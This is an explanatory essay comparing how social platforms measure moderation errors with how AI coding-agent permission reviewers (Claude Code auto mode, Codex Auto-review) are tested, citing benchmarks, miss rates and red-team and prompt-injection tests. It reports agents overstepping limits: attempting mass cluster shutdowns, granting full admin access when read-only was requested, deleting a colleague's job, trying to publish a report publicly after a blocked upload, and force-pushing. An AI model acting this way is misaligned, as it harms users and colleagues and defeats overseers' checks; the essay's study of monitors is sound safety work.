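In Claude Code, listing the branches needs no review because it changes nothing, but deleting them does. The reviewer receives the programmer's request and the deletion command, but not the list of branches that the agent found. A soft denial labelled "Git Destructive" covers deleting remote branches, and none of the documented default exceptions applies. The reviewer then checks whether the programmer authorized the deletion. The rule requires the user to name the destructive operation and its target, and "clean up old branches" doesn't mention deletion, the server or any particular branch, so the reviewer should block the command. The agent can then ask whether the programmer meant only the copies on their own machine.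 If the programmer instead asks the agent to delete two named branches from the server, the reviewer should allow it.

The programmer's settings could change this outcome. Git deletes remote branches with a push, so if the programmer had written a rule allowing every push command, Claude Code might run the deletion without consulting the reviewer. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer regardless of such rules, but it slows the agent because each command has to wait for a decision.

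In Codex, the sandbox stops the deletion first, because reaching the server requires network access. Even deleting a local branch should need approval, since Codex makes the folder where Git keeps its records read-only. By default, the request would go to the programmer, who could see that the command affected the server. With Auto-review switched on, the request would go to the reviewer, along with the list of branches and whatever the agent had written about them.

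OpenAI hasn't published a decision on this example. Deleting branches from a shared server looks high-risk and weakly authorized, so the reviewer would probably refuse. But if the record showed that every branch belonged to the programmer and had already been merged into the main version, the reviewer could reasonably rate the risk lower and approve. Anthropic's reviewer couldn't get this information from the tool results. Its decision is easier to predict, but it will sometimes block harmless deletions.

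### How an action differs from a post

#### Timing and reversibility

A platform can publish a post and review it later, because a post does most of its harm as people see it. A command takes effect when it runs, so an action reviewer has to decide beforehand, without seeing the result. It also has to decide quickly, because the agent waits for the decision. Moderators can spend a day on a hard case, but an agent that waited a day for each command would be useless. The need for speed is one reason for the quick first pass in Claude Code.

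Reviewing actions in advance also requires a default for when the reviewer returns no decision. A platform can leave a suspect post up until it has been reviewed. Claude Code and Codex both refuse an action if their reviewer fails to return a verdict. This is safer, but a technical fault in the reviewer can stop the agent's work.

A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake and take down a harmful one it missed. It can't undo the harm the post has already done, which may be permanent if the post exposed private information. Permanent harm is a more routine concern with agents. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude attempted to shut down processes in roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the commands had been legitimate,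 blocking them would have meant little more than asking the user a question.

When missing a harmful action can do much more harm than wrongly blocking a safe one, the reviewer should need less evidence to stop an action that is hard to undo. It must therefore estimate how reversible an action is as well as how likely it is to be wrong, and it may not be able to judge reversibility from the command alone. Resetting a project to its last saved version is harmless unless there is unsaved work, in which case it may destroy a day's work. Claude Code determines which case applies by checking for unsaved work. A deleted branch may similarly be easy to restore if a colleague still has a copy, but neither company describes a routine check for that.

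#### Authorization and sequences

Platforms mostly apply the same rules to everyone. Permission matters in some areas, such as copyright and intimate images, but no user can authorize another to incite violence. Whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends mainly on permission. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An administrator could have had good reasons to create that role, but the action was wrong because this user had asked for much narrower access.

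As a result, matching is of limited use, although it is one of the platforms' most dependable tools. A copy of a banned image is usually banned too, but a bank of forbidden commands would work only for the few that no user should ever run. Other commands, such as deleting a file, can be right in one session and wrong in another. Developers who want to test a reviewer on cases with agreed answers must store the conversation along with the command. They also need people to agree on what the user meant, which can be harder than agreeing on what the command does. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it.

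Consent also has limits when the action affects somebody else. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and it searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague, whose work the user had no right to cancel.

The same case shows how harm can come from a sequence of actions. Searching for the job was harmless, and deleting it would have been fine if the user had named it, but the agent guessed which job the user meant. Platforms have a similar problem with harassment campaigns, where each post may comply with the rules, but they can judge most posts individually. An agent's actions are nearly always steps in a longer task, so a reviewer needs some of the history. Anthropic's reviewer reads the earlier tool calls and treats a chain of joined commands as one action. Codex's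 reviewer gets the condensed record, but it runs only when the agent tries to leave the sandbox, which may be several steps after the mistake.

Sequences also make errors harder to measure, because a developer has to choose whether to count actions or whole tasks. In one of their tests, Trębacz and colleagues count a harmful sequence as caught if the reviewer would refuse at least one action in it. This measure is sensible when the refusal comes before the damage, but if the reviewer stops only the last of five deletions, the sequence counts as caught even though four deletions have gone ahead.

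#### The agent and the people it affects

When a platform removes a person's post, they can edit it and upload it again, but that takes effort, and they can lose their account after repeated violations. A blocked agent can try something else within seconds, and the prospect of a penalty doesn't deter it in the same way. Its training to complete tasks also encourages it to look for another way. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude next tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

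A refusal therefore has to guide the agent as well as stop it, so both companies tell the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. Because the agent can recover this way, a developer can use a stricter reviewer than would be practical if every block interrupted the user.

The developer also has to examine what happens after each refusal. If the reviewer blocks one action and then approves another with much the same effect, the statistics will show a correct block even though the harm occurred. Repeated refusals may also mean the agent is pursuing something the user wouldn't want, and both systems stop the agent when refusals accumulate.

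An agent's actions often affect people outside the conversation who don't know that an agent was involved. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch, the colleague may notice weeks later and blame someone else. If it sends a customer's personal details to the wrong place, the customer may never find out.

Platforms learn about many of their mistakes from reports and appeals. Developers of agents can't expect as many, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that their reviewer rarely misses anything. They have to keep records and search them. OpenAI logs its staff's requests to Codex, the agent's tool activity and the approval decisions. When security software raises an alert, another AI system analyzes these logs for the security team. This helps explain suspicious events, but if the reviewer approves a harmful action that looks routine, such as deleting a colleague's branch, there may be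 no alert to prompt the analysis.

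## How platforms measure their errors, and what the figures leave out

Much of what platforms publish about their moderation consists of counts, such as posts removed, appeals received and posts restored. A platform can count removals without deciding whether they were correct. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls these figures operational metrics. Precision, recall and prevalence are evaluation metrics, because someone has to judge each post in a sample against the rules.

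Davy gives an example of how much an outsider can learn from counts alone. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more nudity, or Meta's software might have got better at finding it or started removing permitted posts. The number of appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were probably wrong. As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the counts can't show how many were wrong, and Davy adds that some groups appeal more than others.

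### Content found before anyone reports it

Meta publishes a "proactive rate" for each of its rules. This is the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before a user reported it. The rate leaves out posts that neither the software nor users noticed.

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 rule-breaking posts. Its software finds 99, a user reports one more, and the other 900 stay up. The proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that software found first, is 99%, while recall, the share of all rule-breaking posts that were caught, is 10%. The proactive rate would also rise if users stopped reporting posts. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* reports that TikTok puts its proactive removal rate in Saudi Arabia at 99.9%, which means only that users were seldom the first to find the videos it removed.

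### Precision and its denominators

When Meta first published its precision, the share of removals that were correct, it also reported its mistaken removals as a share of everything users had posted. About one in ten removals was wrong, and these mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 posts.

Both statements are true, but the second would sound reassuring almost regardless of how well Meta moderated. Meta removes less than 1% of posts, so even if every removal were a mistake, it could still report wrongly removing less than 1% of posts.

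Precision also leaves out the violations a platform misses. A platform that removed only the most blatant violations could reach a precision close to 100% while leaving nearly all the others up.

### TikTok's 97.6%

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by language. Davy points out that the Act requires these metrics but provides no direct way to refine them, and that the later rules on reporting format did not change their definitions.

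TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) defined an error as an automated removal that the company reversed after an appeal. It gave an error rate of about 6%, but didn't make clear whether that was a share of all automated removals or only of appealed ones. One quarter later, TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* gave a rate of 1.4%.

The software may have improved, but TikTok had also started to include restrictions, such as keeping a video out of the main feed. It restricted about 61 million items that quarter and removed 13 million. It reversed about 945,000 decisions, which is 7% of removals but 1.3% of removals and restrictions together. The comparison is rough because the totals include decisions made by people and some reversals belong to earlier quarters, but adding restrictions to the total probably explains most of the fall.

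For the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2%. For the second half, when the European Commission required all platforms to use a standard template, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives TikTok's accuracy as 91.8%. The definition of "accuracy" had probably changed again, since TikTok's software is unlikely to have suddenly made ten times as many mistakes.

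Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025, 93.8% of them (about 105 million) automatically. It also quotes TikTok's statement that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". If that figure covers the automatic removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day.

TikTok's phrase "automated enforcement decisions" may also include restrictions. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported about 259 million actions on its own initiative in the same six months. If the same percentages applied to all of these, almost six million of the decisions would be wrong.

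"Confirmed as correct" is ambiguous too. If moderators rechecked a random sample of decisions, 2.5 million is a fair estimate. But in its report for late 2023, TikTok counted every decision it had not overturned as accurate. If it still did so in 2025, a wrongful removal that nobody contested would count as correct, and 2.5 million would be a minimum.

The total also covers very different kinds of content. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the total included comments for the first time, which helps explain why removals had jumped from 27.8 million in the previous six months. If comments accounted for the whole increase, they made up three-quarters of the removals. In that case, if precision on comments was 99%, precision on everything else would be only about 93%.

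Accuracy for videos may be lower than 97.6%. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos were 4.8% of those removed, twice the 2.4% error rate implied by the European figure. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different regions and periods, and the worldwide one includes decisions by people.

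In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million pieces of content, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today (2026). If precision stayed the same, about 2.3 million of those removals were wrong. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

### Prevalence

Meta estimates prevalence by having a sample of what users view labelled for violations. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which is the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. Unlike the proactive rate and precision, these measures can include violations that neither software nor users detected.

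Prevalence measures the banned material that remains after moderation, so it depends on how much people post as well as how much the platform catches. It also counts views, so it gives little weight to harm with a small audience, such as a threat that only its target reads.

A platform's measured rate of violating content can change even when the content has not. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for the people who label samples. The same thing happened in late 2025 with nudity on Instagram, where Meta's estimate rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Changing the rules has a similar effect. YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly in 2025 after the platform tightened its policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

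In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The first of those reports included the fall in nudity on Facebook that Meta credited to language models. Meta may well be right, but if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, they may overlook the same posts, and measured prevalence would fall without users seeing any less nudity. Meta could check for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's labels, and publishing how often the two sets of labels differ.

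Outsiders have tried to measure prevalence themselves. In Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers labelled random samples of 500 posts per platform in each of four countries. The sampling was weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. False or misleading claims appeared in about 25% of the sampled material on TikTok, 15% on Facebook and 1% on LinkedIn.

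These percentages are far higher than any in Meta's reports, mainly because the researchers searched for posts on contentious topics such as migration and health, and counted misleading posts whether or not they broke a platform's rules. They would have preferred a random sample of posts and asked all six platforms for one, but only LinkedIn provided it.

### Why recall needs a random sample

Recall is harder to measure than precision because its denominator includes violations that nobody has found. A platform that labels only the posts its software flagged or its users reported will miss these violations, so people have to label a random sample of the posts it left up, including those that nobody flagged.

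Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts with a precision of 90%, so 9,000 of the removals are correct. It leaves a million posts up. People label a random 10,000 of these and find that 30 break the rules, which suggests about 3,000 misses in the full million. The estimated recall is 9,000 out of 12,000 rule-breaking posts, or 75%.

Labelling 10,000 posts takes a lot of work and gives only a rough estimate of recall. With only 30 violations in the sample, chance alone means the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 82%. Labelling 500 posts would take much less work, but more than a fifth of such samples would contain no violations, and the platform would then estimate its recall at 100%.

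A platform can estimate its error rate more precisely from the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation. Every post still needs some chance of selection, including those the classifier rates as completely safe, because the classifier's worst misses will be among them.

### What the first standardized reports contain

In its template, the Commission asks for accuracy, precision and recall, so recall now appears in public reports. The table shows overall figures for six of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of each platform's test data that must have been rule-breaking for those three figures to be consistent.

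| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 100% | under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 86% | 0.15% | 98.9% | about 1% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 84% | impossible |

For every 100 rule-breaking items, TikTok's software caught 93.8 and missed 6.2. Its precision was 97.6%, so it also wrongly removed about 2.3 items, making 8.5 errors in total. Its accuracy was 91.8%, which means those errors were 8.2% of all the items. The total must therefore have been only about 104 items, of which 100 broke the rules.

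TikTok's uploads are very different, since it removes about 0.5% of them worldwide. It probably calculated these figures on material it had already flagged or removed. Its reported recall, 93.8%, is also exactly the same as the share of its removals that were automatic. This could be a coincidence, but TikTok more likely calculated recall by dividing its automatic removals by all its removals. That calculation would leave out harmful videos that stayed up unnoticed, so TikTok's true recall is still unknown.

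TikTok's much higher recall doesn't necessarily mean that its software is better than Facebook's. Facebook's figures are consistent with a test in which nearly everything was harmless, as on the real platform, so its 52% recall may be the more realistic figure. Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations, but its accuracy rounds to 100% because violations are so rare.

YouTube's accuracy would have been the same 98.9% if its software had removed nothing. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught, was 0.15% excluding ads, which is hard to take literally. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative, excluding ads. If software took most of them, that recall would imply about 17 billion rule-breaking items in six months. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated the two recall figures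 differently than that its software catches nearly all rule-breaking ads and almost none of the other rule-breaking content.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same decisions. With its precision and recall, accuracy could not be lower than about 89%.

### The same decisions in two sets of records

The transparency reports now use the same categories as the EU's public database of statements of reasons, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented this as a way to check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements from eight large social media platforms, and found substantial inconsistencies at all eight.

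Some of the largest discrepancies between platforms' reports and their database statements concern automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of fully automated moderation, but its statements describe 99% of decisions as only partly automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X typically acted on the day the content appeared.

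The number of actions often disagrees as well. This table compares actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

| | In the public database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

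Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate, or whether the two differ because of errors, different counting rules or different readings of the law. Platforms supply both sets of records, so actions missing from both wouldn't show up in the comparison. The disagreement over automation affects the earlier figure that 43% of decisions in the database in 2026 were fully automated. If Meta still files its automated decisions under another heading, the real share is higher.

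### Averages across languages and rules

A platform-wide error rate mostly reflects the languages and rules with the most decisions. In late 2023, TikTok's overall error rate was 1.4%, but rates ranged from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. TikTok counted as errors only the decisions it had overturned, so Greek users may have received worse decisions or may just have appealed more.

The DSA asks platforms to report accuracy by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported it by country. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. A country's average can hide poor accuracy in one of its languages. Belgium has three official languages, for example, and a classifier could do well in French and badly in German without the Belgian average showing it.

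The differences between rules can be even larger. In TikTok's late 2023 report, software made 68% of the removals under the rules on mental and behavioural health, but 0.6% of those under the rules on youth safety. An error rate for automated decisions therefore gives almost no indication of how well software would handle youth safety if TikTok automated those removals later.

### Which measures a developer should publish

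Developers of action reviewers can avoid many of these problems by stating what they counted and what they divided by. The following measures would cover both kinds of error and the burden on users.

| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of allowed actions | allowed actions that people judge harmful | all allowed actions in a random sample |
| Recall | harmful actions blocked | harmful actions blocked plus the estimated number allowed |
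| Precision | blocks that people judge correct | all blocks |
| False positive rate | harmless actions blocked | all harmless actions reviewed |
| Interruption rate | tasks in which the user had to step in | all tasks |

"Allowed" should include actions that never reached the reviewer because a sandbox or a standing permission let them through. Otherwise, a developer could improve the reviewer's figures by sending it fewer difficult actions. Developers should also publish results for reviewed actions alone, since the two denominators can differ greatly. In OpenAI's illustrative count, the seven refusals were about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions.

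Harmful actions are probably much rarer than rule-breaking posts, so developers will need large samples. If people rechecked all 713 approvals in OpenAI's count and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 240. At that rate, a million approvals would include roughly 4,200 harmful actions. It would make sense to sample deletions, uploads and permission changes more heavily, as long as routine actions still had some chance of selection. A developer should also publish the sample size and margin of error, so that readers can tell when "no misses found" is weak evidence.

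Platforms weight posts by views because a widely seen post can do more harm. Agent actions have no equivalent of views, and counting each action once would give a deleted temporary file the same weight as a deleted customer database. A developer could report misses by severity and by whether anyone could undo the damage. It should also break down the results by rule, type of tool, language of the user's request and whether a person was present. When it changes a definition, it should publish results for the same period under both the old and new versions, so that readers don't mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the reviewer.

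People have to do at least part of the labelling, and they need to see the user's request and the result of the action as well as the command. This raises a privacy problem that platforms mostly avoid with public posts, because an agent's records may contain a company's code or a customer's details. A developer might have to rely on sessions from its own staff or from users who agree to share them, and neither group is a random sample of users.

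Outsiders can't study agents the way Science Feedback studied social media, because they can't search other people's agent sessions. When a platform didn't supply data, Science Feedback's researchers could still find public posts through the platform's search function and third-party tools. For agents, large customers could label samples from their own logs, or developers could give auditors access under confidentiality agreements. Unless one of these happens, nobody outside the company can check its figures.

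## How often action reviewers err

Published miss rates for action reviewers range from under 1% to 93%. Most of that spread comes from differences between the tests, especially in how clearly the user had told the agent what it was allowed to access or change.

### Anthropic's first test

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, it gave results for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, which it used to measure wrongful blocks. The second, used to measure misses, was 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Employees had refused some of these at the time, and others were found later. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

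| | Wrongful blocks, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first pass stopped about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, and the second cleared all but about 40 of them. The second pass also let through about five of the 52 overeager actions that the first had stopped.

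Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it concerns things a real agent tried to do while helping a real user. It is also the least certain number in the table, because it represents only nine misses in 52 actions. Another 52 of the same kind might easily have produced six misses or thirteen. The standard error is the square root of 0.17 × 0.83 / 52, or about 5 percentage points, so two standard errors either way gives a range of 7% to 27%. The Wilson interval, a common correction for small samples, gives roughly 9% to 30%.

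Even this range is approximate, because it assumes the 52 actions are a random sample, when Anthropic could include only actions that somebody had noticed. If the unnoticed ones were also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

The 0.4% figure is much more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. But some of the 40 blocked calls may have been harmful. If one in 1,000 real calls was harmful, the reviewer probably blocked about eight of them correctly, and the true rate of wrongful blocks was nearer 0.3%.

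### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, taken from OpenAI's internal use in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them, but a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. If the users were right, the other 0.9% were wrongful blocks.

That looks worse than Anthropic's 0.4%, but the two companies send different actions to their reviewers, so neither percentage reveals which reviewer is stricter.

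OpenAI measured misses on synthetic cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data.

When OpenAI added injections that deleted or altered data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed these actions mostly because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. Some of the "misses" were therefore disagreements about whether the action should have been labeled as one to block. OpenAI didn't publish the number of synthetic cases, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error like the one for Anthropic's 52 cases.

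The lower miss rate of OpenAI's reviewer (9.7%, against 17% for Anthropic's) does not show that it is better, because the rate was measured on synthetic cases, which can be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of its synthetic cases, though these involved a different kind of harm.

### Retests in the summer of 2026

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had not received. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

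On the unseen attacks alone, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it had originally missed 12% of that set too, it would now miss just under 8%. The improvement was therefore probably real and not just memorisation of the attacks Apollo had shared. But Anthropic didn't publish the strengthened version's rate of wrongful blocks, and a reviewer can reduce its misses by blocking more. Anthropic also warns against applying the 7% miss rate to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the reviewer.

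In a study with 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review was 5.83%.

These results are weak evidence of how well the reviewers work. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. In Full Access mode, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Codex's protections evidently prevented many attacks. But Full Access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the test can't separate their effects. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

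None of these tests measures the harm that reviewers miss in everyday use. Anthropic's analysis of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged comes closest. A model graded each session, and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that did serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request from the user. Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the 2.4% is neither a miss rate nor an estimate of how often users suffer such harm.

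### The same rates when harm is rare

Suppose a reviewer with Anthropic's original error rates judges 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The 100 is invented, since neither company has published the real figure.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 400 | about 483 |
| Allowed | 17 | about 99,500 | about 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The reviewer catches 83 harmful actions, misses 17 and wrongly blocks about 400 harmless ones. About 83 of every 483 blocks are therefore correct, a precision of about 17%. An allowed action has about a one in 5,900 chance of being harmful.

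The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from just 52 test cases, but this barely affects precision, which is about 19% if the true miss rate is 9% and about 15% if it is 30%. The number of harmful actions matters far more. Precision would be 68% with 1,000 harmful actions instead of 100, and 2% with ten.

A reviewer's precision can therefore fall because the agent has improved. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a better agent halved the harmful actions in the example to 50, the same reviewer's precision would drop to about 9%, even though only eight or nine harmful actions would now get through. A developer that published precision without recall would appear to be getting worse.

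Low precision is tolerable here because the agent has to retry only once after most wrongful blocks. But the errors add up over a long task. At 0.4% per action, a session with 100 harmless reviewed actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent.

### Mistaking a request for consent

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for a project), and Claude decides to force-push. The reviewer identifies that a force push can destroy work but treats the request as permission for it, though the user may only have wanted tidier code. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as standing permission.

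A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't fix these misses, because the reviewer had already detected the danger. Requiring users to spell out every operation would reduce them, but it would also block actions users clearly wanted. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Some of these cases have no clear answer in the conversation. Two careful colleagues could read "clean up the PR" and disagree about whether it permits a force push. Anthropic could label its 52 cases because employees had objected or someone had flagged the action afterward, but the reviewer has to decide before the action runs.

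### AmPermBench

The first independent test of auto mode, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on requests like these. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four routine chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files that a project no longer needs. The prompts varied in how precisely they identified the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. In response to them, Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something.

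In one paper's test, Claude Code's auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the imaginary user had authorized (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of the paper, gives the underlying counts and puts wrongful blocks at 19.8%.

| | Out-of-scope actions | Missed | Permitted actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
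| Judged by the reviewer | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Never sent to the reviewer | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

#### Actions the reviewer never received

Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, and Claude Code allowed such edits without review. In some tasks, the command-line tool the agent expected was unavailable, so the agent instead edited the file that recorded the system's state. For the task of removing stored files, the overall miss rate was 92.9%.

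Anthropic exempts these edits from review because users can inspect and reverse them later. That reasoning works for ordinary source code, but less well when a file controls something outside the project. The test setup probably exaggerated the problem, since a real company is less likely to keep the state of its servers in an editable file in the project folder. Still, a miss rate that covers only reviewed actions would leave out harmful edits that skip review.

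#### Actions the reviewer judged

The other row of the table is more worrying because the reviewer did about as well as it would have by blocking actions at random. It blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions it judged and 32% of the permitted ones.

The reviewer was evidently more cautious when an action looked dangerous, but that didn't help it identify which objects the user had meant. According to besthub.dev, the overall miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as requests went from single objects to broad groups. In riskier settings, wrongful blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

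These results are consistent with Anthropic's. If auto mode wrongly blocked 32% of harmless actions in normal work, nearly every long session would be full of refusals, but Gusto, an Anthropic customer, finds at least one refusal in only about 10% of sessions. Real traffic consists mostly of routine commands that any reviewer would find easy, whereas AmPermBench consists of hard cases, and more than half of its actions were out of scope.

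That high share is typical when researchers deliberately make instructions vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 variants of 69 tasks, with no reviewer or user to approve their actions. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets were the main reason they acted on the wrong object.

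The labels also help explain the gap. In AmPermBench, the researchers decided which objects the user would allow, and Claude Opus, with human checks, judged whether each action stayed within that set. The reviewer received only the conversation, so if the prompt never mentioned a restriction, a reasonable decision could still be wrong according to the label.

### The same test on newer products

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. It labelled actions by checking their targets against the benchmark's reference answers, without using a model as judge. Its figures are the newest published for all three products.

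The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with one sentence added to the user's request, stating the scope of the permission. For instance, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only stored files in the development area that belonged to the user and to a particular component.

| | Misses, original request | Wrongful blocks, original request | Misses, scope stated | Wrongful blocks, scope stated |
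|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Yang and colleagues found that this was because the reviewers had not been told about the restrictions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

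The miss rates of 8% to 26% in tests with a stated scope are therefore a better measure of how well the reviewers apply rules. They are close to Anthropic's 17% miss rate for real overeager actions, but the tests are too different for the agreement to mean much. The higher rates show the risk of giving an agent a vague request and relying on the reviewer to work out the limits.

#### Comparing the products

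Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached a reviewer, so Claude Code's 54% should be compared with the matching earlier figure of 70.3%, not with 81%. The new test had only 24 out-of-scope actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 72%, so the reviewer may not have improved at all.

The reviewer doesn't make the same decisions each time. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions three times with the original requests, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A single run could have given a miss rate anywhere from 42% to 67%.

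The agent seems to have become more careful. Of the actions that reached the reviewer, 91 of 160 were out of scope in the first test and 24 of 76 in the second, although the labelling had also changed.

Codex's 93% figure doesn't describe the reviewer's normal workload, because the researchers made Codex seek approval for commands that changed something inside the sandbox. In its default setup, many of those commands would have run without review. The reviewer's low rate of wrongful blocks is partly due to how rarely it blocked anything.

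#### Stronger models and more information

Giving a reviewer a stronger model may not help it guess the missing rules. When Yang and colleagues tried this, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex's reviewer and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code's. Trębacz and colleagues, however, reported that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions.

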